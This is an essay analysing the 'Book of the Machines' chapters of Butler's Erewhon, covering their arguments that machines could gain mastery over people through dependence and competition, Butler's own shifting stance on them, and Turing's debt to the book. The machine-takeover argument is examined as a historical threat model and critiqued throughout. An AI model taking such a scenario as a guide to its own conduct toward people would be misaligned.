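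His evidence supports his case better than his metaphor does. Vapour-engines already oil themselves, signal their needs to their attendants and control their own speed with a governor. Flywheels smooth out their motion, and railway carriages have buffers. He adds that improvements which provide against emergencies "are being selected for perpetuity". This trend is observable, and selection by use should keep it going. Of all his replies, this comes closest to showing that something is likely.

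Selection by use is likely to produce machines that need less and less rescuing. Whether that amounts to life depends on the definition, and it gives no reason to expect consciousness, because an owner gains nothing from a buffer that can feel. The examples are also limited, because an engineer foresaw each of these emergencies and built a device to meet it, whereas the animals in the comparison can sometimes manage in situations that nothing prepared them for. Selection by use could favour such general adaptability only if owners wanted it and paid for it, and for many jobs it would be cheaper to buy a second narrow machine.

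## How do useful machines become masters without a fight?

Some of the people the treatise author answers concede that machines may one day hear and speak perfectly well, but say they will do so for people's benefit. People keep a machine only while it does its job, and a kind that stops being useful dies out. They see the vapour-engine as just "a more economical kind of horse". On this view, selection by use guarantees that machines stay servants.

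This objection is strong because it starts from the treatise author's own account of how machines evolve. He doesn't dispute the objection's points, but answers in chapter 24 of Butler's novel that the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He thinks machines come to rule by serving, so their good service doesn't reassure him.

His reply needs a sense of "rule" that could apply to a thing with no wishes. He comes closest to giving one when he claims that machines serve people only if people serve them in return, on the machines' terms. An engine stops if nobody feeds it coal, and it may burst and kill people if they run it badly. This claim is weak on its own, because a farmer also has to milk his cow on time or she falls ill, yet he is still her master because he can sell her. Her needs would start to look like orders only if he could not do without her. Much of the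 argument in chapters 24 and 25 is about how people come to depend on machines in this way.

### Dependence

The Book of the Machines imagines that every machine vanishes at once, including knives, levers and clothes, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanical laws. It says mankind would then die out in six weeks. A few miserable individuals might linger, but within a year or two they would be "worse than monkeys".

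The six weeks are a guess, but the general conclusion is hard to deny. It supports the case of the treatise's writer less than it seems to, though. He has stretched the word "machine" to cover clothing, and people can depend on coats, as they depend on wheat, without being ruled by them. The conclusion also relies heavily on the loss of knowledge, since people who remembered how to make a knife would soon have one. He also concedes that machines need people just as much as people need machines. The example also rules out Butler's 1863 proposal to destroy every machine. The treatise's writer accepts this and asks people to destroy only as many as they can do without.

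Butler's example of steam, in chapter 25, is better because it concerns one recent machine. Steam allowed the country to support more people, and the population grew. If steam power suddenly stopped, he says, the country would fall into anarchy rather than return to its earlier condition, because it would be as if the population had doubled overnight with no more food. The population of England and Wales grew from about 9 million in 1801 to nearly 23 million in 1871, though steam was only one of the reasons.

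A hypothetical example shows how this kind of dependence builds up. Suppose a country can feed 10 million people without steam power and 20 million with it, and its population grows by 1% a year once steam power arrives.

| Years since steam arrived | Population | People without food if steam stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 million | none |
| 20 | 12.2 million | 2.2 million |
| 40 | 14.9 million | 4.9 million |
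| 60 | 18.2 million | 8.2 million |

After about 70 years the population has doubled, as in the treatise. The engines in this example don't have to improve. If people gave them up at the start, they would lose some comfort. Sixty years later, giving them up would starve nearly half the country, because people had kept having children and so became dependent on steam without deciding to.

The weak point in the example is the word "suddenly". A country that withdrew steam over a century, while families had fewer children, might get back to 10 million people without a famine. The treatise does not consider this. Its best answer would probably be that competition would prevent anyone who started such a withdrawal from continuing it.

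### Struggle by proxy

According to the treatise author, animals progress by struggling with one another, because the weaker die and the stronger breed and pass on their strength. Machines cannot struggle, so they have "got man to do their struggling for them". A man who encourages good machines and scraps bad ones does well, or at least thinks he does. If he does not, he falls behind his competitors, becomes uncomfortable in various ways and perhaps dies. The treatise author says the machines do not mind if man destroys a whole race of them, provided he replaces it with a better one. They punish him for using inferior machines, for not trying hard enough to invent new ones, and for destroying machines without replacing them. The treatise author thinks people ought to do exactly what the machines punish, and do it quickly.

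The "wrath" that Butler attributes to machines can be understood as the harm done by a competitor's lower price. Suppose two mill-owners each spend 10 pence to make a yard of cloth and sell it for 11. One buys a new loom that cuts his cost to 8 pence, and he lowers his price to 9. The other must match that price or lose his customers, but at 9 pence he loses a penny on every yard. He can buy the new loom, find another trade or go bankrupt. If he buys it, both men are back to earning a penny a yard, but their old looms are scrap and neither can return to them.

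In his 1863 letter, Butler described a process of selection by use that relies on owners preferring the handier machine. That preference can fade, but competition can keep the process going without it. A mill-owner may dislike a new loom and still have to buy it because his competitor has one. The same applies to countries that might go to war, where the penalty for having worse machines is heavier.

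It also raises a doubt about who the master is. The mill-owner is giving way to his competitors and customers. If all the owners agreed to keep their old looms, or a government ordered them to, the new looms could not prevent this. One could therefore say that competition rules people and makes them buy the machines. The treatise author could rightly answer that this makes little difference to the mill-owner, but it makes a large difference to the remedy. If competition is the trouble, people need an agreement that binds everyone, and they might not need to smash any machines.

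### The people who tend machines

The treatise's author asks how many people spend their whole lives tending machines day and night. He counts the stokers, the miners who dig the coal, the merchants who sell it, and the crews of the trains and ships that carry it. He suspects that more people already tend machines than tend other people.

Whether people serve machines depends on where one stops counting. A miner digs coal for an engine, the engine drives a mill, and the mill makes shirts, so one could just as well say the miner serves whoever wears the shirts. Horses also needed many grooms, farriers and growers of oats. In the autumn of 1872, a few months after *Erewhon* came out, an outbreak of horse influenza halted much of the transport in North American cities. People learned how badly they depended on horses, but they had no reason to conclude that horses were in charge.

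The treatise author leaves out that people who earn their living from machines have a reason to defend them, which may be part of why Erewhon had a party of machinists willing to fight. But workers may defend the machines they operate and still oppose new ones that could replace them. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, worked with machines themselves and attacked the ones that threatened their wages.

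### A comfortable bondage

The people who predict that nobody will resist would accept life as the machines' horses and dogs, and the treatise author condemns them. They expect the machines to rule "with a rod of iron" and to want servants who gather their food, educate their young, nurse their sick and bury their dead. They also expect the machines to be eternally at war with each other, with people doing most of the fighting. Most of mankind, they argue, will accept this for the sake of cheaper food and clothing. They think custom will also prevent resistance, because no single step will offend anyone's sense of what is due to him, and the desires of people and machines will never clash badly enough to cause a conflict.

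The example of the two mill-owners shows how clothing becomes cheap. They had little choice about buying the new loom, but once both have it, their customers are delighted to pay 9 pence a yard instead of 11.

The treatise author agrees with much of this. He and his opponents both use the phrase "imperceptible approaches" for the way mastery arrives. He does not deny that the bribe works, and complains that machines have preyed on man's preference for his material interests over his spiritual ones. But he never promises that there will be no conflict, and he talks of machines tyrannising over people. He explains how service turns into mastery, but only his opponents forecast a bondage so comfortable that nobody ever fights it.

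The comfort lasts only as long as people remain in some way useful to the machines. The people who welcome this future expect that condition to hold because they think machines will always need attendants. But selection by use favours machines that need fewer attendants, and the Book of the Machines already mentions engines that oil themselves. The comparison with horses is also less reassuring now. People kept enormous numbers of working horses until engines could do the work more cheaply, then stopped breeding most of them, and they didn't have to dislike horses to do so.

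The treatise author never makes this reply. He says that the idea that his race could be surpassed horrifies him as much as the idea that his ancestors were not human, and that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of them had been another kind of being. This gives his readers a reason to resist, which the letter of 1863 had not done, but a poor one. It is only a feeling, and it does not fit the rest of his treatise, where he says that the human body took its present shape through chance and change over many millions of years.

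*The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI*, Blank's essay on these chapters, gives a better reason. Blank compares pets with children, since others make the important decisions for both. Children grow out of this by taking on responsibility, which includes the freedom to decide badly. People who left such decisions to machines would remain children, however well the machines looked after them. The treatise author needed an objection that holds even if the machines are kind, and this one does. It does not apply to every step on the way, though, because a man who hires a steam shovel gives up some digging but still decides where to dig.

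### How long people have to resist

The people who accept the machines' rule add that it will hardly come within ten thousand years, "or ten times that", and they ask whether it is wise to worry about anything so remote. The treatise author, however, is alarmed by the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing and wants to hold them back while people still can.

The apparent disagreement about speed is mostly a matter of timescale. The Book of the Machines gives no date for the takeover, and it measures machines against an assumed twenty million years of conscious life. Ten thousand years is 0.05 per cent of that, and a hundred thousand is 0.5 per cent, so a change can be extremely fast by this standard and still not concern anyone alive.

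The two sides' real disagreement is about whether people can safely wait. The treatise author admits that a rebellion now would cause "infinite suffering", but argues that a later one would be worse. The invented country with the growing population shows how he could be right. Its machines might be ten thousand years from ruling anybody, yet it has only a few decades to give up steam without a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to resist has to do so before resistance would cause too much harm, and that point can pass long before any machine is in control.

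This is probably the best argument in the treatise for acting early. But it still depends on how likely the takeover is, and we can't infer that from how much people rely on machines. If the chance is small, he is recommending certain and enormous suffering to prevent something that would probably never have happened. He also doesn't mention that people would learn more about where their machines are heading if they waited.

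### The Erewhonian ban

"The Book of the Machines" calls for an immediate end to all mechanical progress and the destruction of every improvement made in the last three hundred years. Its author would have preferred five hundred but accepts three hundred as a compromise. The Erewhonians then argued for several years about whether to spare a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled that it was dangerous and agreed on a limit of 271 years, which was just long enough to include the mangle.

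The episode is silly, but it shows a fault in the proposal. The treatise author never gives a test for which machines are dangerous. He fears machines that regulate themselves, but a limit based on age does not separate a self-regulating engine from a mangle. At best, such a limit is easier to enforce than a separate judgement on every device.

The ban on new inventions probably matters more than the destruction of the recent machines. If the Erewhonians had smashed those machines but gone on inventing, they might have repeated the last three centuries of progress. Instead they banned new designs, and they burned the workshops and the books on mechanics, which made old designs hard to copy. Even if people still preferred handier tools, none would appear. Erewhon punishes illness as a crime, and its law treats an inventor as if he had typhus fever, one of the worst offences.

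The ban plunged the country into misery, and the reaction against it nearly succeeded. In the civil war that followed, the anti-machinists used every known improvement in weapons and invented several new ones, because the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, from the Colleges of Unreason, insisted on it. Evidently even opponents of machinery could not risk fighting with worse machinery than their enemies. The same professors persuaded the victors not to carry their principles to a logical conclusion. The narrator believes that without them the country would have kept no mechanical appliances at all, which the treatise's author estimated would kill everyone in six weeks.

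Erewhon eventually recovered. When the narrator arrives, the fields are beautifully cultivated, and he enters the capital along a road that used to be a railway. So in the novel, a country can break its dependence on machines and do well afterwards, though Erewhon lost half its people in the process. But Erewhon was protected in a way few countries are. Mountains cut it off from the rest of the world, so no foreign manufacturer could undersell it and no better-armed neighbour attacked. This protection may soon fail, since the narrator goes home to a country that never stopped building machines, and plans to return and take the Erewhonians away as plantation labour.

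Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) mentions the Butlerian Jihad, a past crusade against thinking machines. Blank explains the name as an allusion to Samuel Butler, and Ali (2025), in *A Butlerian Hauntology*, traces its inspiration to the Book of the Machines.

### Machines as limbs

The one serious reply to the Book of the Machines takes up an idea from Butler's 1865 article, that man is a "machinate mammal" whose machines are limbs outside his body. Its author argues that animals carry all their limbs with them, while a man's may be scattered around the world, some of them hundreds of miles away. When a man digs, the shaft of the spade serves as an extra bone in his arm and the blade as a new kind of hand. The author even describes a leg as only a better wooden leg than anyone knows how to make. He thinks civilisation and machinery have advanced together, each helping the other.

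The rival author classifies people by horse-power, meaning the number of limbs they can command, and only millionaires have them all. Leading bankers and merchants can talk to each other across the country in a second, while the poor wait days or weeks for the same news. A rich man can attach a special train to himself and go wherever he likes, which a poor man cannot do. The author also keeps the article's view that the poor look up to the rich as a dog looks up to a man.

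In *Lucubratio Ebria*, published in the *Press* in 1865, Butler wrote that a man with the power of a thousand horses is more highly organised than a man with the power of one, but not therefore better. The Erewhonian makes no such reservation in the extracts the narrator gives.

The limb theory is a good answer to the argument from dependence. According to the article, no known race has ever lived without tools, and one that did would not be human. If so, the six-week thought experiment is like cutting off an animal's legs. The animal would die, but needing its legs to survive does not make it a slave to them.

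The limb argument is much weaker as an answer to the treatise author's forecast. A spade is a good example of a limb because it does nothing until somebody picks it up. But the treatise author is worried about machines that increasingly run themselves, and he has argued that their descendants may become conscious. Such machines would be much less like limbs, and the rival author gives no reason why machines must remain limbs. He could be right about the machines of his own day and the treatise author right about those of the distant future, especially since the treatise author admits that existing machines are harmless.

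The rival author fears that machines may make people so equal in strength, and life so easy, that the weak survive and pass on their weakness. The human body might eventually become a rudiment, like the lump on the tobacco pipe, leaving nothing of man except soul and mechanism. The treatise author has a similar fear, that man will become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Both expect people's bodies to matter less and less, but they disagree about whether the people who are left will be in charge.

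Neither author is very consistent. The rival author worries that machines will make people equal, but also holds that they have turned the rich into a superior kind of animal. Neill (2014), in *The Machinate Literary Animal*, argues that the rival author's fear of degeneration and belief in natural ranks undermine his praise of progress. She also notices that the treatise author sometimes sounds like his opponent, as when he says that an astronomer has to make the telescope part of his own identity, which is more or less the limb theory. She finds a further tension between the treatise author's belief that every human action is inevitable and his followers' determination to change the future by destroying machines. This tension seems less serious, because a persuasive book can be one of the causes of what people do, as the treatise was in Erewhon.

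The larger problem with the limb theory is that a weaver does not own his loom as he owns his arm. By the rival author's reasoning, the loom is one of the mill-owner's limbs, and the weaver who feeds it thread all day has practically become another. Competition still forces the owner to buy the next loom, and the weaver still needs the wages. Even if no machine ever wants anything, most people could end up depending on machines that they cannot refuse and do not control. Their masters would then be the few people who own many machines. Neill remarks that this hardly seems to bother the rival author, who if anything admires it.

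## Did Butler believe it?

Butler wrote both sides of the Erewhonian debate, and the novel doesn't show which side he was on. Outside the novel, he commented on the machine chapters several times between 1872 and 1901. In 1872 he called their theory absurd, and in 1887 he said he had advocated part of it, but both times he had a motive to be less than fully truthful.

The treatise claims that machines could be alive and that they will supplant mankind. Butler later came to believe a version of the first claim, but there is no good evidence that he ever believed the second.

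### The letter to Darwin

*Erewhon* came out anonymously at the end of March 1872, and some reviewers took the machine chapters for an attack on Darwin. Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May to explain himself (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). He calls the idea that machines are about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He says he first developed it "for mere fun", then put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was "Butler's analogy", meaning *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the clergyman Joseph Butler, who was no relation.

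Butler says he kept the target secret partly because the book already contained as much unorthodox religion as it could bear. Explaining it would also have made the argument less plausible, and he was counting on that plausibility to help the book succeed. He also believed that people think harder about a puzzle, a principle he credits to advertisers, who used to paint "Who is Griffiths?" on walls (Griffiths made safes).

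Darwin answered, and Butler visited him on 19 May. In a letter of thanks, *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, he told Darwin that the preface to the second edition would set him straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, dated 9 June, Butler says that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He calls the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and, still without naming the book they are aimed at, is surprised that no reviewer has guessed it.

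The preface adds little to the letter as evidence, because Butler wrote it within weeks of the letter and told Darwin what it would contain. He badly wanted Darwin's good opinion. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, notes that Darwin had been a friend of Butler's father since their schooldays. Allen doubts the disclaimers, and remarks that a satirist who expects readers to miss his intention "is writing in the wrong genre".

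But the wish to placate Darwin explains only part of what Butler wrote. He needed to say he wasn't laughing at Darwin, but he could have done so without calling the takeover absurd. Calling it absurd made his position more awkward, since so much of the treatise uses Darwin's theory, and a writer who draws a ridiculous conclusion from a theory usually means to ridicule the theory. He therefore needed another target for the ridicule. One might suspect that he thought of the *Analogy* only after the reviews appeared.

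### The bishop's method

According to the editors' notes on Butler's letter, Joseph Butler compared the principles of divine government in the Bible with those observable in nature to argue that God created both. His main opponents were deists, who believed in a creator but rejected the Bible as his revelation. He answered that nature contains the same kinds of difficulty as scripture, so anyone who accepts that God made nature despite them has no right to reject scripture because of them. He claimed only that this was probable, but he thought that even a modest probability should guide conduct when the stakes are high enough.

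His opening chapter, on life after death, is the best place to see the method at work. It resembles the start of the Book of the Machines quite closely:

| Step | Joseph Butler on a future life | The treatise author on machines |
|---|---|---|
| A great change has already happened | An unborn child becomes an adult, and a worm becomes a fly | A hot ball of rock produced conscious animals |
| Another may follow | People may survive death in a state as different from this life as this life is from the womb | Machines may develop a mind as different from animals' minds as those are from plants' |
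| Nobody can rule it out | Nobody can show that death destroys the mind | Nobody can show that animal life is "the end of all things" |
| People should act on the possibility | They should take religion seriously | They should stop the machines now |

The treatise author even asks whether there is already "enough analogy" to make people seriously uneasy about the future. This makes Butler's account fairly credible, and so does the history of the text. Butler told Darwin that he started with the joke and found a target for it later. The argument from the cooling earth is in *Erewhon* but not in the letter of 1863. In the letter, Butler calls for the machines to be destroyed at once but treats their victory as certain, whereas the treatise author argues from a possibility, as the bishop did. These differences are what we would expect if Butler turned an old joke into a parody.

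The *Analogy* would also have been a strange target to invent for Darwin's benefit, because Darwin had quoted it at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*. Butler may not have noticed or remembered this.

The evidence is still circumstantial. Many other writers argued by analogy, and Atmore reads the chapters as partly a parody of natural theology in general, the attempt to learn about God from nature. His main example is William Paley, who compared animals with watches. The parody also covers only part of the treatise. The passages on steam, population and competition owe very little to Joseph Butler, and a parody of the *Analogy* did not need them.

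### From mechanism to mind

Butler told the story differently in *Unconscious Memory*, published in 1880. Here he began with a real problem in Darwin's theory. Darwin had traced living things back to one or a few original germs, and Butler wanted to know where these came from. He didn't think they could have travelled from another world, since slow ones would die on the way and fast ones would burn up like meteors. A humanlike creator didn't fit either, since the theory of evolution implied that such a being must himself have evolved. That left the possibility that life had grown out of lifeless matter, so he asked whether a living thing might be just a very complicated mechanism.

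Butler's example is a cat that pounces on a clockwork mouse. A better toy could stop and start, seem to eat, and wash its face with its paws, and people might at first mistake it for a living mouse. A machine with a suitable response to every emergency of life might fool them permanently. Butler wonders whether a man is just a toy mouse that runs for seventy or eighty years instead of half as many seconds. If so, machines could come alive by getting more complicated, and he writes that we are "certainly doing our best to make them so".

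This is hard to reconcile with Butler's assurance to Darwin that he had developed the idea "without a particle of serious meaning". But he doesn't say in 1880 that he had believed the conclusion. He says he picked a hypothesis because one has to start somewhere, "no matter how much one distrusts it". He found it very amusing and felt he would have to leave it sooner or later.

He also says that he believed more in the rival theory, that machines are limbs. He still thought it the best way of looking at machines in 1870 and 1871, while he was writing *Erewhon*. He gave it only a couple of pages because he had lost his old article and because "there was more amusement in the other view". This means that when he finished the Book of the Machines, he preferred a theory in which machines are not a separate race and so cannot conquer anybody.

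His memory was not very reliable, though. He admits that he can't remember exactly where he stood in 1863, and he misdates the article on limbs by two years, as he did again in 1901. By 1880 he had also fallen out with Darwin and built his own theory of heredity, which gave him a reason to present his early journalism as the start of something serious.

That theory did develop from Butler's writing about machines. He had treated machines as limbs, and he then tried treating parts of the body as machines. If an eye is a tool that its owner made, the owner must have made it without knowing how. With enough practice, people can do things without thinking, as a good pianist can play thousands of notes while talking about something else. Butler therefore proposed that an embryo grows eyes by habit, unconsciously remembering how its ancestors did it.

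For this to work, parents and children must in some sense be the same person, and Samuel Butler found the argument he needed in Bishop Joseph Butler's essay on personal identity. If a man of eighty is the same person as the baby he grew from, he reasoned, then the baby can claim to be the same person as its parents, and so on back to the first cell. He had reached this point by about the spring of 1874, two years after telling Darwin that the bishop's *Analogy* was his example of specious reasoning. He was now using an essay from the same volume to support a theory he believed.

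At the start of *Life and Habit* (1878), the book in which he set out his theory of inherited memory, Butler claims no scientific value for the work and says he only wants to entertain. By the end he insists that he is in "very serious earnest", and admits that he did not seriously believe in his subject when he began to write. Allen quotes both remarks and describes Butler as "a satirist captured by a serious thought". Biologists abandoned inherited memory of this kind long ago, but the book shows that Butler could start with an idea he didn't believe and come to believe it as he wrote.

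Butler's claim that machines could be alive changed in a similar way. In 1863 he had started by treating life as a form of mechanism. By 1880 he thought it better to "start with every molecule as a living thing" than to start with dead matter and add life later, though he had only recently come to this opinion. On this view, a steam engine would have some life and consciousness because everything does.

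In *Luck or Cunning?* (1887) Butler went further, writing that he had "advocated" the livingness, or quasi-livingness, of machines in *Erewhon*, and that all his later work on biology developed from those chapters. His argument there starts from the view of some biologists that only protoplasm, the soft substance inside cells, is really alive. If so, Butler says, the hard skin on a man's heel is no more alive than his boot. He argues that if the skin has a little life because a living man uses it, the boot must have some too, and that anyone who denies life to the boot must end by denying it to ninety-nine per cent of the body.

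Allen relies heavily on the 1887 remark as evidence of what Butler was doing in 1872. It is weak evidence, because Butler adds that he did not at the time "yet fully know what I was driving at". He also says that a machine has even an "aroma" of life only while somebody is using it, as a boot comes alive, so to speak, when a man puts it on. This undermines the forecast, because machines that are alive only in use are poorly placed to replace their users. Even in 1887, then, Butler was much closer to the theory of limbs than to the treatise author.

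Butler says little about his motives in his last account, the preface of 1901. He lists the articles and rewritings without mentioning Joseph Butler or calling any of it a parody. He says he is not "particularly proud" of the preface of 1872, which he blames on inexperience and on letting success go to his head, but he doesn't withdraw anything in it. The nine years of rewriting are better evidence that he cared how the piece read than that he believed it, since writers also revise work they mean as a joke.

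### Whom do the chapters satirise?

One joke in the treatise supports Butler's denial that he meant to ridicule Darwin. Its fictional author, who wants to smash the machines, argues from evolution throughout, yet the thought of non-human ancestors horrifies him, as it did many Victorians. Butler makes him look foolish for this. A satirist attacking Darwin would hardly have mocked Darwin's opponents.

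Many readers have nonetheless agreed with the reviewers of 1872 that the treatise satirizes Darwin's theory. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* calls the Erewhonian ban on machines a harsh parody of the theory and an attempt to reduce it to absurdity. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, also reads the treatise as satire. On his account, Butler was pressing Darwin on the origin of the first germ of life, which Darwin had either ignored or attributed to lifeless matter without saying so.

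Gonçalves is right that this question led Butler to the machines, if the story Butler told in 1880 is true. But Butler could have seen a gap in Darwin's theory and tried to fill it without mocking the theory, and he says he was one of Darwin's enthusiastic admirers in those years. In *Luck or Cunning?* he dates his campaign against natural selection from 1877, five years after *Erewhon*, so reading the novel as part of that campaign makes him Darwin's enemy too early.

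Atmore takes a middle position that seems more plausible. He thinks the chapters are less critical of Darwin than most people suppose, but he counts Darwin's comparison of natural selection with selective breeding among the things they satirise. This would explain how reviewers could so easily misread Butler's intention. Darwin, like Joseph Butler, argued from analogy, so a parody of loose analogies meant for one of them may also apply to the other.

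The historian and critic Lewis Mumford took Butler more seriously in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). According to the artist Joost Rekveld, who reprints Butler's 1863 letter on his website, Mumford thought only the call to destroy all machines should not be taken literally. This reading fits the letter, where the demand includes every lever and wedge and is plainly ridiculous, but it fits Butler's own testimony less well, because in 1872 he called the takeover itself absurd.

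Other readers admire Butler chiefly for his foresight. The Marginalian (2022) places him "a century and a half ahead of his time", and the blog Rough Type suggests that the letter may matter more now than ever. They may well be right, but a forecast's accuracy is no guide to whether the forecaster believed it, because people sometimes guess correctly in jest.

### Can a parody be sound?

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Neither condition depends on what the author believed, so Butler's disbelief can't refute the treatise. But by admitting to distortion, he warned readers that some of its steps are bad. He never said which, so they have to test each step, as Atmore does while leaving open how serious Butler was.

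A parody of this kind also needs a conclusion that everybody already rejects. Butler implied that if reasoning by analogy can make the rule of machines look plausible, it is a poor reason to believe in a life after death. Once a reader stops finding the rule of machines absurd, the parody no longer counts against the bishop. But the reasoning is no better, because the step from a cooling earth to conscious engines still shows only that such engines are possible, even if they exist one day.

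In November 1874, within three years of the letter to Darwin, the leading biologist T. H. Huxley defended half of the joke in earnest. He argued that animals are automata, whose feelings affect their actions no more than the whistle affects a locomotive. Butler wondered whether the machine chapters had influenced Huxley. He pointed out in *Luck or Cunning?* that anything that helps prove that living beings are conscious machines equally helps prove that machines are unconscious living beings.

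The arguments about steam and competition don't rely on the joke. A country could come to depend on its engines, and competition could force a mill-owner to buy a better loom, even if engines were nothing like animals.

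## How much of Butler is there in Turing's thinking about machines?

Turing certainly knew *Erewhon*. He listed it in a 1950 paper, mentioned it in his talk roughly a year later and, by his mother's account, had liked it since his teens. It is much harder to show that the novel shaped his work. Both men compared the making of machines with evolution, but Turing imagined one experimenter trying to produce an intelligent machine, while Butler imagined crowds of buyers who only wanted a useful one.

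### Turing's acquaintance with the book

The only evidence of when Turing read *Erewhon* comes from his mother Sara's 1959 memoir, which Gonçalves quotes. She recalls that he read some fiction in his late teens and was particularly fond of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers* and of *Erewhon*, which "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine".

Turing's mother may well have remembered which novels he liked, and he mentions Mr Pickwick in his 1950 paper, which gives her some support. Her remark about the intelligent machine is only a guess, made nearly thirty years later. She printed his talk in the same memoir, so she knew that it ended with *Erewhon* and may have reasoned backwards from that. Turing was in his late teens around 1930, but the earliest signs of his interest in machine intelligence come from the war, when he discussed chess-playing machines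 with other codebreakers. Nothing from the years between connects the two periods.

By 1949 other people were linking Turing with Butler. On 9 June that year Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, lectured against the idea of thinking machines, and *The Times* reported his view that no machine would write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing told the paper that he didn't think one could "even draw the line about sonnets", though he said another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, replied in a letter published on 14 June. He urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and thought that even materialists would want to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines".

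Turing very probably saw this letter, since it criticised him by name in a national newspaper. It may have reminded him of *Erewhon* sixteen months before his paper came out. But it also suggests that people could easily think of Butler when discussing clever machines, even without a special interest in him. George Orwell had discussed the novel in a BBC broadcast for schools in 1945.

Turing also had a friend who was an expert on Butler, P. N. Furbank, who published a study of Butler in 1948. They met at the end of that summer, and Furbank became one of Turing's two closest friends and later his chosen literary executor. It would be surprising if they never talked about Butler, but Gonçalves cites no record of it. The friendship also began too late to explain much in Turing's 1948 report on intelligent machinery, which Turing was finishing at about the time they met.

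### The entry of 1950

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) cites Butler as "Erewhon, London, 1865. Chapters 23, 24, 25", followed by the title of the treatise. The entry comes first in the bibliography only because the list is roughly alphabetical. Turing never mentions Butler in the text, so we can't tell which idea he wanted to credit.

Few people remember chapter numbers for twenty years, so Turing probably had notes or a copy of the 1901 edition at hand when he made the list. This is better evidence that he was interested in Butler as an adult than anything in his mother's memoir.

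His wrong date might come from the revised edition. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* (Standard Ebooks), Butler says that in 1865 he rewrote his first article on machines for a London paper, and a reader skimming for a date could have picked up the wrong one.

Ordinary carelessness could explain this just as well. The same bibliography dates the London edition of Bertrand Russell's *History of Western Philosophy* to 1940 instead of 1946. It gives the last page of Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper as 189 instead of 198, and it attaches the title of one paper by the logician Stephen Kleene to the journal details of another. The journal may have introduced some of these errors. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a later reprint of Turing's paper, notes that the typescript is lost and that the journal's editor left some faulty cross-references in the printed text.

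### The child machine

Turing's main comparison with evolution comes near the end of the 1950 paper, and it starts from the amount of work needed to program a machine to play the imitation game. In this game, his test for machine thinking, a machine tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation. He thought a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish the programming in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

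Turing wanted a faster method, and proposed that programmers imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. If so, programmers could write something like it fairly easily, and the machine could then be taught the rest. Nobody could expect to design a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse.

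Turing saw "an obvious connection between this process and evolution" and matched the parts. Butler's selection by use fits beside them:

| Evolution | Turing's child machine | Butler's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine | The design that makers copy |
| Mutations | Changes to the child machine | Makers' alterations to the design |
| Natural selection | The experimenter's judgment | Buyers' preference for the more useful kinds |

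Turing hoped that his process would be faster than evolution for two reasons. The survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them faster. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations, because if he can find the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will cure it. Butler had said in 1863 that human selection works faster than natural selection. He also warned that people make mistakes, which Turing does not mention.

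The table covers only the design of child machines. Turing's other stage, teaching them, has no counterpart in the Book of the Machines. A vapour-engine runs no better after ten years of work than when it was new, so Butler's machines improve only when somebody builds better ones. A child machine would also improve during its working life, through rewards, punishments and orders in a simple language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, though he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

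### Evolution as a search

Turing had already brought evolution into *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He described a "genetical or evolutionary search" that looks for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Langdon quotes the remark in a bibliography of genetic programming, a field in which researchers breed computer programs by selection. Turing took the success of evolution as some support for his view that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search.

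Turing used evolution differently from Butler, who asked what would become of machines if people kept choosing the more useful ones. Turing was asking what thinking is, and he saw in evolution an example of a search that had found remarkable things without any thinker.

Turing's report comes closer to Butler in its discussion of what he called the cultural search. Turing says that a person on his own develops no intellectual power. He has to spend about twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, and may then add a few discoveries that others take up. The whole community therefore carries out the search for new techniques, much as Butler's machines come from countless people who copy what they have inherited and alter it slightly. But Turing used the idea to explain how people find new techniques, not to predict how machines would develop.

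In 1950 Turing illustrated two ways of searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random. The answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Working upwards finds it on the 31st try, while random picking, with repeats allowed, takes about 150 tries on average. Although the systematic method is faster here, Turing preferred the random one for teaching machines. He thought that many different kinds of behaviour would probably satisfy a teacher, and that a systematic search might have to go through an enormous stretch containing none of them first. He added that evolution has to use the random method, because there is no way to record which genetic combinations have already been tried.

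### The random tape

Turing returned to randomness in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, the talk that ends with a reference to *Erewhon*. He suggested giving each machine a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s in equal numbers, which would determine the machine's choices as it developed. An experimenter could then partly control the development by faking some of the choices.

Suppose he fixes ten choices, each between two options. A machine with an honest tape has a chance of one half of making each choice in the same way, so its chance of matching all ten is:

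(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Turing concluded that about one unfaked machine in 1,024 would develop as far as the faked one. He warned that the figure could not be exact, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea and because the faked machine's unfaked choices might also have been lucky.

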